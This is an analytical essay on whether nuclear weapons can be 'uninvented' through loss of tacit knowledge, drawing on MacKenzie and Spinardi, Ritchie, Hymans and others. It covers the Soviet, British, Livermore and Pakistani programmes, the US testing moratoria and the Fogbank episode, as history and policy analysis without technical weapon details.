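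The last limit is that there may be a cruder route to a bomb. Every well-documented programme since 1945 seems to have treated its first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so the size of these programmes may exaggerate the minimum effort needed. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that people who had obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon by ordinary means. Teller dismissed such claims as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote an analysis stressing how much skill and experience a terrorist group would need, which still found that one might succeed. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that this analysis gave a better account of the difficulties, but nobody was known to have tried the crude route, and they wouldn't rule it out.

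Of the three qualifications, the possibility that a crude weapon needs much less tacit knowledge limits the conclusion most, because losing that knowledge would then do little to prevent someone from building one. Knowing that a task is possible makes people try harder, and related industries give them a head start, but in both cases they still have skills to acquire.

### Why skill is not enough

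MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and can steady an otherwise unstable situation. A state that decided to rearm after a long gap would need time to relearn how to build the weapons, even with full records. They suggest that in a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other countries might discover the effort before it succeeded.

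That hope depends on control of fissile material. Producing the material has usually taken far more money and staff than designing the weapon, and has been far more visible. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. A state that has to produce its own material therefore gives others plenty of time to notice and react. A state or group that could buy it would skip the most conspicuous step and have more reason to try a quick, crude design. MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, amid alarming reports of smuggled material, and they thought its control urgently needed strengthening.

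Their other addition is a change in what states want. It follows from their second premise, since people can re-create tacit knowledge by practice, and a government that wants a weapon badly enough will fund the practice. They quote the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who held that weapons will stop spreading only if nations come to believe they are safer without them. But they doubt that argument alone would be enough. They turn to actor-network theory, a school of sociology that studies how the backers of a technology win over other people and organisations, partly by giving them new goals that the technology serves. Uninventing a weapon would presumably require similar work in reverse, to give the institutions that now depend on it something else to do. They say that they have not even begun to sketch how abolition might be made to last.

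### Irreversible disarmament

In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that nuclear disarmament should be irreversible, but few people had thought in detail about what that would involve. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) uses the uninvention thesis to explain what irreversibility could mean, and treats it as a matter of degree. A state that has dismantled its weapons but kept the parts could rearm easily, while one that has also given up the factories and materials could not.

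Ritchie describes a nuclear weapons programme as a system that joins materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. It survives only while people keep funding it, recruiting for it and believing in it. What he calls unmaking therefore involves losing tacit knowledge, but also closing plants, dissolving organisations and the public no longer seeing the weapons as legitimate. He illustrates what the end point might look like with a quotation from an earlier book by MacKenzie. In a world with no car factories, petrol or roads, where no living person had driven and everyone was content with other transport, the car would in a sense have been uninvented, even if libraries still had manuals on motor mechanics.

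His best evidence is the decline in the United States' ability to conduct explosive nuclear tests, which the country had tried to preserve. It stopped testing in 1992, and a 1993 presidential directive required it to be able to resume within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists they could call back. But a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the whole process would "have to be reinvented, not simply resumed".

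This fills part of the gap in the 1995 argument, because a rich state was trying to keep a skill and seems to have largely lost it in less than thirty years. But equipment decayed along with knowledge, and nobody has separated the two effects. The witnesses aren't all new either, since a John Hopkins of Los Alamos is on the sociologists' list of interviewees. In 2017 the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, estimated that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some of the usual requirements, but that a fully instrumented test would take two to three years. The ability to carry out a sophisticated test seems much easier to lose than the ability to carry out a simple one, as with the weapons themselves.

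Ritchie treats the thesis as better established than the original paper did. He writes that the paper shows tacit knowledge to be essential to a weapons programme, but it said only that the weight of the evidence pointed to an important role. He is more cautious about his own conclusion, calling his analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. He grants that a state determined to rearm, whatever it took, would probably manage it. He adds that former weapons staff would keep their skills for a time, and that a civil nuclear industry could preserve some of those skills for longer.

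Some strategists have suggested that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another through their ability to rebuild them, an idea known as weaponless deterrence. This deterrence becomes less reliable if skills fade. Ford regarded that as a problem, but Foreign Policy In Focus found it encouraging because old knowledge may be less of an obstacle to disarmament than people suppose. Both reactions are reasonable, since slow rearmament gives everyone more time to respond to a cheat but might also give a long lead to a country that has kept its skills better than others.

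### South Africa

South Africa is the nearest thing to a real case. It began work on nuclear weapons in the 1970s, had six by the time it ended the programme in 1989, and did not publicly admit that they had existed until 1993. The political scientist Steven Flank, whose work Ritchie draws on, studied how the coalition behind the South African bomb formed and then broke up.

The South African case supports the claim that a working nuclear weapons programme can end because a government's aims change. The people who had built the weapons were still available when the government gave up its arsenal, so the programme did not end through a loss of skill.

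South Africa's programme gives less support to the claim about tacit knowledge. In their newspaper article, Mackenzie and Spinardi say the country had to some extent taken short cuts, and in the academic version they call it a possible exception to the pattern of large and laborious programmes. They add that American intelligence knew about the programme and could follow it in reasonable detail. This fits their hope that others would detect an attempt to rearm, though detection didn't stop South Africa from building its weapons.

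No one knows whether South Africa has lost the skill to build nuclear weapons. An engineer who was thirty when the programme ended would be sixty-seven in 2026, so the two generations that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind have not yet passed. Even after they pass, only an attempt to build the weapons again would show how much of the skill the country had lost.

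## Blueprints and people in the spread of nuclear weapons

Several countries have built their first bomb with some of another country's secrets. They were in much the same position as a future state that tries to rebuild nuclear weapons two generations after giving them up, with its archives intact but its designers gone. No country has tried that. If documents were enough, such a country would need only the fissile material and some competent engineers. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi expected that even people trying to copy a bomb would struggle and might end up with a different one.

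The table covers the first five countries to test a bomb. "Contact" means working with people from a team that had already designed one.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Contact | Attempt to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of one |
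| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

### The Soviet Union: papers without people

Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos on the central parts of the plutonium bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. In the second half of 1945 these papers reached Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues. Khariton's group was already working on its own design but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

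No Soviet scientist had worked on the American project, and nobody from it joined the Soviet one, so the Soviets had the papers but no one to explain them. Stalin gave the work very high priority, yet it took four years, slightly longer than the American project. When Khariton named seventy people he wanted for the first Soviet design laboratory, he had to explain why he needed so many, and he ended up needing many times that number. Most of the trouble came from engineering and production, in which the scientists had little experience, and in 1948 the project brought in a veteran mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy. The finished bomb was very similar to the American one, though its builders saw minor differences.

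Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He isn't a neutral witness, since his scientists gained any credit that the spies lost. Some of the repetition may also have been done to check the information rather than to acquire skill, since a team with stolen papers can't question their author. The Glasgow physicists, by contrast, believed a surprising result about sapphire partly because they had watched the man who obtained it.

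The papers did save the Soviet team some effort. Together with the project history that the American government published in 1945, they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

### Britain: people without all the papers

More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, spread across its divisions, and several of them, including Fuchs and Geoffrey Taylor, had central roles. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration. The British had agreed to leave their written records behind, so the veterans compiled a manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the laboratory's work and, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers away with him.

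The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but their knowledge of how to make the components was patchier. Twenty people could not have taken part in everything that a staff of thousands did, and someone who knows what a finished part should be like may not know how it was made. In 1944 planners expected a post-war atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Practical problems arose even where the British felt sure of their knowledge. The team often had to invent production techniques, which the women on the production line then practised until they got them right.

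The British bomb also stopped being a copy. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, reluctantly changed the central part of the design over a safety concern, and the team changed it again in 1951.

Lack of skill was only one reason why Britain took five years. Other government bodies obstructed the release of skilled staff, and the country had fewer resources for producing fissile material. The team also had to repeat experiments because it had left the detailed results at Los Alamos. Those results were explicit knowledge, which a set of tables would have supplied. Comparing the Soviet Union with Britain therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of having papers from the effect of having people, because the British had people but lacked some of the papers.

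### Livermore: every paper, and a new design

Livermore had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of Livermore's first staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Its founder, Edward Teller, had spent the war working mainly on ideas for a hydrogen bomb, and its core staff were about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. The Los Alamos administration treated the newcomers correctly and gave them some technical help. But Los Alamos staff resented Teller's criticism of their work and felt they had not received due credit for the first thermonuclear explosion, so working together in person was not always easy.

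Livermore's first two tests, on 31 March and 11 April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the bomb. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Dennis concludes from these failures that competent people with equal access to classified information could still find it difficult to make a weapon. But Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos, and both failed bombs used a novel design. The failures therefore show only that records of one design didn't enable newcomers to make a different one work. The same people might have been able to copy a Los Alamos bomb from its drawings, and a state with archives but no designers would presumably try that first.

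Livermore could also take risks, because the United States had a working arsenal whatever happened to the new laboratory's bombs. A country testing its first bomb has good reason to choose a design it is confident in. This may partly explain why overseas programmes did so much better at their first attempt. Up to the mid-1990s, all their first tests seem to have succeeded. MacKenzie and Spinardi had heard rumours of an early Indian failure. An informed source told them that the rumours were false, but that India had run into a serious problem.

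They admit that this record counts against a strong version of their own view, in which the skill passes only from master to apprentice. The Soviet Union, France and China all got their first bomb right without working closely with anyone who had designed one. Because a programme chooses when to test, these successes show only that the teams had enough skill by then, not that they needed little. The record still fits the weaker premise that people can re-create the skill by practice.

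### France and China

Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort, but they had helped produce fissile material, not design weapons. By 1957 the French project employed more than 750 people besides those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years.

The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 and then broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, two of the designers left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who received basic training in finding and refining uranium.

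### Why the table gives no figure for the delay

Subtracting one row of the table from another does not give a reliable estimate of how much time experienced people save. Britain, the only country to have had them, took a year longer than the Soviet Union, the same time as France and about four years less than China. Depending on the comparison, contact with veterans would seem to have added a year, made no difference or saved about four years. The start dates are also a matter of judgment. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans starts the British project in 1946 and the French one in 1954, so that each took about six years. With those dates, veterans would seem to have added two years to the British project compared with the Soviet one.

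Better dates wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that all five countries had to produce fissile material while they were designing the bomb. If producing the material takes *F* years and designing the bomb takes *D* years, the time to the first test, *T*, can't be shorter than the longer of the two:

*T* ≥ max(*F*, *D*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs five years to produce the material and, at the same time, four to design the bomb. Advisers who cut the design work to two years won't bring the test forward. Losing its best designers won't delay the test either, unless the design work then takes more than five years. The table gives *T*, but the argument about tacit knowledge is mostly about *D*. Producing material didn't hold Livermore up, because it could draw on the national stock, but it wasn't trying to copy anything.

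The five countries also differed in how badly they wanted the bomb and how much they could spend on it. The United States was fighting a world war. In France, by Hymans's account, several prime ministers tried to avoid dealing with the decision to build a bomb, and the country still tested one in less than six years.

The later move from atomic to hydrogen bombs may not be a better comparison, because by then each country had a team that had already built a bomb. The move took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step, and the designers they interviewed seemed to agree. But the quick progress would also make sense if tacit knowledge mattered a great deal and these teams had already acquired much of it.

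### Pakistan: a supplied design and a man who came home

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested successfully in 1966. One official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can make a cake on the first try. According to accounts that MacKenzie and Spinardi cite, Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of the design.

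Dennis adds that, if news reports can be trusted, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. This would make Pakistan the most informative case, because it would have had both a proven design and some material and would have lacked mainly the ability to use them. Dennis thinks the gift had little effect on how fast Pakistan built its own bomb. But the evidence is weaker here than in any other case. It comes from officials and press reports, and the programme was secret, so outsiders can't say when Pakistan could first have put a bomb together or how much later that would have been without Chinese help.

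The career of A. Q. Khan, the engineer who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, shows more clearly what a person can know that a design does not contain. Khan had worked in Europe for the enrichment company URENCO. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he left in 1976 with stolen designs for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials. He later said that his long stay in Europe and his "intimate knowledge" of its countries and manufacturers had been an asset, and that Pakistan had working prototypes within two years.

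The designs and the list were explicit knowledge, and a courier could have carried them. Khan's familiarity with the firms is harder to classify, but it was probably mostly relational, since he could have written much of it down but nobody would have known in advance which parts to ask for. Khan was boasting, and enriching uranium is a different job from designing a bomb. But his account suggests that some of the experience that speeds up a programme is knowledge of people and suppliers, which has little to do with the kind of judgment the American designers described.

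Khan also fits a wider pattern. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for significant parts of their programmes. They send their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories, often under civil programmes, and then bring them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Carrigan also points out that the Soviet collapse did not lead to an exodus of unemployed weapons scientists to states that wanted a bomb, as Western governments had feared. Dennis mentions an apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have worked in Iran.

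If Carrigan is right, the "contact" column in the table leaves out a lot. It lists China as having had none, but the Soviet Union trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. They presumably learned a good deal of the tacit knowledge that a weapons programme shares with a civil one, although they didn't learn to design bombs.

Carrigan also describes how Iran had plenty of information on building centrifuges, but many of its machines destroyed themselves because technicians weren't taking a simple precaution during assembly. The engineers eventually worked this out, but Carrigan estimates that they lost a number of machines and probably some weeks. One sentence from an experienced colleague would have prevented this, much as one sentence about the capacitor would have helped the laser builders.

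### Libya: equipment without an organisation

Khan later became a supplier himself. He sold weapon designs and production equipment to Libya, North Korea, Iran and perhaps others, according to Perkovich's (2006) review of a book on Khan's network. Dennis reports that Khan apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing nuclear weapons. Libya had started with almost nothing, according to The New York Review of Books, but could buy what it needed with its oil money.

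Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons project after 33 years, by Hymans's dating, without ever coming close to a bomb. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the system Khan was offering, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to assemble a weapon.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gives a different reason for the failure in *Unclear Physics* (2016), a comparison of Libya and Iraq. As Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016) summarises it, Muammar Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein weakened their own states to keep power, and so neither could manage his nuclear programme or monitor its progress. According to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, Saddam split the Iraqi state into fragments, while Gaddafi did more damage by dismantling Libya's institutions in pursuit of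 a "stateless state". In a talk that the Vienna research centre VCDNP summarised, Braut-Hegghammer also argued that neither leader had made the bomb his top priority.

Libya lacked skilled people, a working organisation and perhaps a determined leader, so we can't tell from its failure which of these it needed most. The failure does show that a country can have money, designs and imported equipment and still make little progress towards a nuclear weapon.

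### Skill or management

Hymans thinks analysts have underrated management throughout the history of nuclear proliferation. He lists seventeen states that made a dedicated attempt to build a bomb. The seven that started before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, in about seventeen years on average, and Iran's case was undecided. If the spread of knowledge and technology had made the bomb easy to build, the later states should have been quicker. Most of them also had nuclear experience, having run a research reactor for years before they began.

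The average of seventeen years is weaker evidence than the number of failures, because it comes from only three countries. South Africa took five years and North Korea twenty-nine, and without North Korea the average falls to about eleven.

Hymans argues that scientists work well when their leaders respect them as professionals. This means giving them ample resources, letting them control their own work and winning their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this in states with strong institutions and impersonal rules than in states run through personal favour. His example of good management in an unpromising setting is China, where General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from political interference under Mao. He contrasts this with Yugoslavia, where the nuclear programme was poorly organised and lost scientists to the West, according to a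 review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). After India's test in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to build a bomb, but they couldn't.

McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, debated Hymans's book with him. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, accepted that good management helps but pointed out that it doesn't always come from strong institutions. The Soviet Union was ruled through personal power and still ran the second-fastest programme in history. The United States ran the fastest, yet it scores below Britain and France on the measure of government capacity that Hymans used. Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, thought that trained people and industry also mattered, and that Yugoslavia's failure had more to do with emigration than with bad leadership. Hymans replied that strong institutions make good management more likely but don't guarantee it, and that his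 measure was crude.

Kampani's point about Yugoslavia suggests that skill and management are less opposed than they look. Badly treated scientists leave and take their tacit knowledge with them, and those who stay learn less if they can't admit mistakes or talk to colleagues in the next building. A good manager's job is largely to keep experienced people together long enough to learn the work and teach it to others. This would also explain Hymans's finding that badly run projects gain much less from foreign help than well-run ones, since a supplied design is of little use without people who can work out what it leaves out.

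The management and skill explanations lead to different predictions for a well-run programme that has documents but no experienced people. If management were all that mattered, such a programme should copy a bomb with little trouble. The Soviet project was well run by Hymans's standards, but it had a great deal of trouble, most of it in engineering that its scientists had never done before. Skill seems to explain better than management why even the good programmes had to repeat so much work, though management seems the better explanation of why some programmes failed altogether.

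### Has the barrier fallen?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that technical difficulty no longer does much to stop states from building nuclear weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concludes that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any state can now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. More than a dozen countries have developed centrifuges independently.

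This is good evidence that people can re-create difficult skills without a master to teach them, and that doing so gets easier as the general level of engineering rises. But Kemp studied the production of fissile material, not the design of weapons. His finding counts more against the hope that other countries would notice a state rearming, because a state that makes its own centrifuges from ordinary materials gives them less to notice. Kemp also grants that one hard part remains, which is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He suggests that Libya, and possibly Iraq, may have lacked this ability, so on this point he agrees with Hymans.

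Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, gives more weight to the lack of skill. He found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly, although they belonged to networks that traded nuclear and missile technology. He attributes this to their lack of tacit knowledge, which made them depend on more experienced states such as Pakistan, and he recommends that governments concentrate on influencing those suppliers. He and Kemp can both be right, because a technology may be within nearly every state's reach and still take an inexperienced state many years to master.

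### Slower, but seldom stopped

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He expects a programme without it to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He cites North Korea in arguing that a state with money, time and a civil nuclear industry will be difficult to stop if it makes the bomb a priority. He still considers the delay valuable because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. The delay helps in this way only if other governments know that the programme exists.

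There is fairly good evidence that lack of skill slows programmes down, though nobody can say by how much. The evidence is mainly the work that the Soviet and British teams had to redo, and very little of it comes from how long they took.

The claim that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops states from building nuclear weapons is harder to check. Ten of Hymans's seventeen states succeeded, and the six failures have competing explanations. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor, for instance, and Fuhrmann suggests that Brazil's need for a bomb may have faded. In Yugoslavia the loss of trained people may have been decisive, so "seldom" is more accurate than "never". Governments also have little reason to admit that they gave up because their scientists weren't good enough.

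Every programme on the list belonged to a state, which could usually pay hundreds or thousands of people to learn by trial and error for years. Re-creating tacit knowledge depends on this kind of practice. A small group that has little money and must stay hidden can't do the same, so a lack of skill that would only delay a state might stop the group altogether.

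## How weapons knowledge is lost, recorded and remade

Countries that have never built a bomb find it hard to learn how, but that doesn't show that a country that has built thousands can forget. The uninvention argument also has to assume that, once the work stops, the skill is lost when the people who have it die. The United States is the best place to check this assumption because it has stopped nuclear test explosions twice, from 1958 to 1961 and since 1992. It kept its weapons both times, so its experience shows the effects of stopping part of the work, not of disarming.

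### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that confidence in calculations had grown during the pause, as experienced staff left, and that it was misplaced.

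Three years is too short for much knowledge to die with the people who hold it. But while testing was stopped, the laboratories could not find out when a calculation was wrong, and they were also losing staff who had seen calculations fail. Once testing resumed, designers could again compare their predictions with explosions.

The only evidence is what a few people remembered about thirty years later, but it suggests that a gap in practice can damage know-how long before the people who have it die.

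### From testing to stewardship

The anthropologist Laura McNamara came to Los Alamos in 1997 as a doctoral student and spent six years there observing and doing research. In *Representing Time* (2002), she describes testing as a cycle that renewed both the weapons and the people who made them. The armed services expected a weapon to last 15 to 20 years, so the laboratories were always designing replacements. Each test took between six months and five years to prepare. Several were under way at any time, so people were constantly using all the skills involved, and newcomers learned by joining in.

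The tests were too few to establish reliability the way a manufacturer might by trying out a thousand light bulbs. They cost too much to repeat, and the laboratories were usually busy with the next design. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), an Air War College student paper, gives an average of six test explosions for each new American model. Military planners trusted the weapons largely because they trusted designers with a long record of successful tests. The title of *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006) comes from a senior engineer who used to point to Nevada on a map and tell colleagues that truth came from there.

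Congress halted nuclear testing in 1992. Los Alamos shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 to 1996, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a replacement for testing, called stockpile stewardship. Under it, the laboratories use computer simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of parts from stored weapons, and data from old tests. The laboratories must certify every year that each type of weapon still works. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, described the old method as a sequence of designing, testing and producing. Under the new one, staff look for changes in ageing weapons, evaluate them and respond.

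The programme brought the laboratories several billion dollars a year but did not replace everything that testing had provided. A senior designer told McNamara that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only had the tests. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, "and in the future, who will certify their replacements?"

By 2006 McNamara thought the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy", considering how many experienced people had left. Los Alamos was recruiting more new staff than she would have expected, and nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the American deterrent. The recruitment is good evidence that the institution had survived. The lack of a challenge is weaker evidence of skill, because outsiders cannot tell whether a confident designer is also a good one.

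The laboratories' interests had also changed. In the 1980s they had argued that skill would fade without tests, but from 1995 their funding and reputation depended on showing that they could manage without tests. McNamara's paper was published by Sandia, the laboratory that does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, which is a reason to treat her verdict with some of the caution due to the designers' earlier testimony.

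### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facility except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the weapons complex, planned to refurbish the W76 submarine warhead and needed more Fogbank.

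The agency knew from the start that this would be difficult. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by GAO, Congress's investigative office, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had known how to make the material had retired or left. The agency planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute.

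None of this went as planned. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other weapons after 2003. It paid for more work there the next year, but staff did less than intended, though they still learned that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality. The new facility opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, which left only half the planned time for relearning. The agency had also dropped the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that this assumption is often wrong.

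In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for the laboratories and plants, an effort it called "Code Blue", but still missed its September deadline. The first refurbished W76 was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million was spent on solving the production problems, $23 million on a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the substitute twice.

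*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, explained the cause. The original process had worked because of a condition that its makers never documented, tested or controlled. Modern methods changed that condition without anyone realising that a later step depended on it. After investigators found the connection, they worked out what the later step needed, and the plant began to deliberately provide and monitor it.

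The agency denied that it had ever forgotten how to make the material. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that retirements had complicated building a new plant, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. This is hard to square with GAO's findings, or with the title that Los Alamos chose. But the agency could be right in a narrow sense if it still had the recipe, because what it lacked had never been in the recipe.

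People on different sides of the argument over new warheads have used the Fogbank case. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that supporters of a new generation of warheads had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to replace the old ones. The disarmament group concludes from the Los Alamos article that existing programmes can keep the stockpile reliable, and that Fogbank only needed some emphasis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought GAO's findings showed that bad planning was at least as much to blame as a lack of trained staff.

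GAO's dates support the criticism of planning, since the facility and the warhead were each about a year late. But the agency had set aside two years for relearning because it had lost the skill, and poor management used up half of that time. A well-run project might have met its deadline, but its staff would still have had to discover what the original makers had not known.

### What sort of loss Fogbank was

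The decisive piece of knowledge about Fogbank was unknown even to the people who made it, which is the third possibility set out earlier. Better records would have saved some other knowledge that was merely unwritten. But interviewing every retired worker would probably not have revealed the condition on which the process depended, because they had no reason to mention it. The new team could specify the condition once they had found it, so it wasn't unwritable. In Collins's terms, it was relational tacit knowledge of the kind that people use without noticing.

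Fogbank therefore doesn't quite fit the premise that knowledge dies with its holders, because nobody knew the fact that mattered most. The ability to make the material depended on people, equipment and habits that happened to work together. The plant could have kept that ability through years of staff turnover, as long as the rest stayed the same. It could also have lost it while all its staff were alive, if an attempt to improve the process had changed a step that mattered.

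This strengthens the premise in one way, since a country that stops production may lose things that interviews couldn't save. But the loss wasn't permanent. Remaking Fogbank took about eight years from the decision to refurbish the warhead, with interruptions in funding, and the people who did it understood the material better than its original makers had. They also had a pilot plant, several laboratories and a government willing to pay, which a country that had disarmed two generations earlier might not have.

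The end of nuclear testing had made an exact copy of Fogbank more valuable. In 2000, computer models at Los Alamos could not show conclusively that a substitute would behave exactly like it, and the Navy strongly preferred the original because it had a record of successful nuclear tests. By 2007, better models had made a substitute more credible. Whether a weapon can be remade therefore depends partly on whether it must be identical to the original. Explicit knowledge can sometimes remove the need for a lost skill by giving people good reason to trust an alternative.

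### Recording the people who were leaving

The laboratories began trying to save their knowledge soon after testing stopped. McNamara divides these attempts into three types: collecting documents and objects, questioning experts, and training successors.

Los Alamos started an archiving programme in the early 1990s and worked with companies such as IBM and Xerox on scanning and retrieval. Like the other laboratories, it had decades of drawings, memos, reports, mock-ups of parts and inputs for computer models to archive. Livermore began a similar project in 1993. A year later, that project grew into a group that included other American weapons sites, the Defense Department and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

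Sandia filmed groups of weapons experts discussing programmes they had worked on, then transcribed and indexed the recordings so that others could search them. Filming people in groups seems sensible, because one veteran may mention something that another thought too obvious to say. But no one in such a group can supply a fact like the one missing from the Fogbank process.

Los Alamos and Sandia used training programmes to try to pass on more than records could. In the late 1990s, designers at Los Alamos set up the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS), which gave new designers two years of classified training, ending with a thesis defence before senior designers. At Sandia, about a dozen junior engineers a year entered an internship on the laboratory's weapons work. From 2001, the internship could count towards a master's degree.

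These efforts never became a single plan for the whole complex. In 1999 the Chiles Commission, which Congress had asked to study how to maintain the country's nuclear weapons expertise, criticised the Department of Energy for having no comprehensive plan to manage knowledge or replace experts. According to McNamara, the main reason was that most staff cared more about maintaining existing weapons than about knowledge that might be lost later. Some people also doubted that stewardship needed the full range of design and testing skills.

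Politics and security concerns also hindered efforts to preserve weapons knowledge. In 1998 Sandia planned a flight test of a bomb guidance system and described it as practice for its engineers. Critics accused the laboratory of evading limits on new weapons design, and the project was abruptly stopped. The next year "Steal This!", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the laboratories were building a searchable network of weapons knowledge so complete that a spy could take nearly every design secret at once. That network never came into existence. Making knowledge easier for successors to use also makes it easier for thieves to use, which gives laboratories a reason to leave some of it scattered or unwritten.

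Few people have evaluated the results. Buffett concluded that Livermore was failing to bring different generations of scientists together deliberately or to capture tacit knowledge in its information system. But she was a student whose profession was nursing, and she wrote that neither department responsible for nuclear weapons had recognised the problem, although the archives, films and courses of the previous twenty years suggest otherwise.

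She makes a useful comparison with civil nuclear power. In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency began helping its member states preserve knowledge about running power plants, and its 2007 conference on the subject included over 100 papers from 40 countries. Power companies can compare their methods in public, whereas weapons laboratories can discuss theirs only with a few people who have the right clearances. Secrecy therefore makes weapons skills harder to preserve as well as harder to spread.

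### Facts saved and judgment saved

McNamara watched a retired Los Alamos scientist annotate data from a 1980s test. Many things could have affected the quality of the data, and he told her that someone without testing experience might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said.

His notes would preserve some of what he knew. If he wrote that a reading was unreliable and why, a successor could use it correctly without ever having seen a test. He had more trouble passing on the ability to suspect a reading he hadn't annotated. A successor might learn some of that by studying many such notes, as a student learns from worked examples, but would still need to try it on new data and find out whether the suspicion was right.

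McNamara doubts that knowledge can be stored. She argues that a memo written for a test made sense to the people preparing that test, and that once the work is over the memo is an inert object until somebody uses it for something new. Her argument is a good reason not to measure success by the number of pages scanned. It goes too far if it implies that the records are of little use, because stewardship relies on old test data, and a designer who has the data is much better off than one who doesn't.

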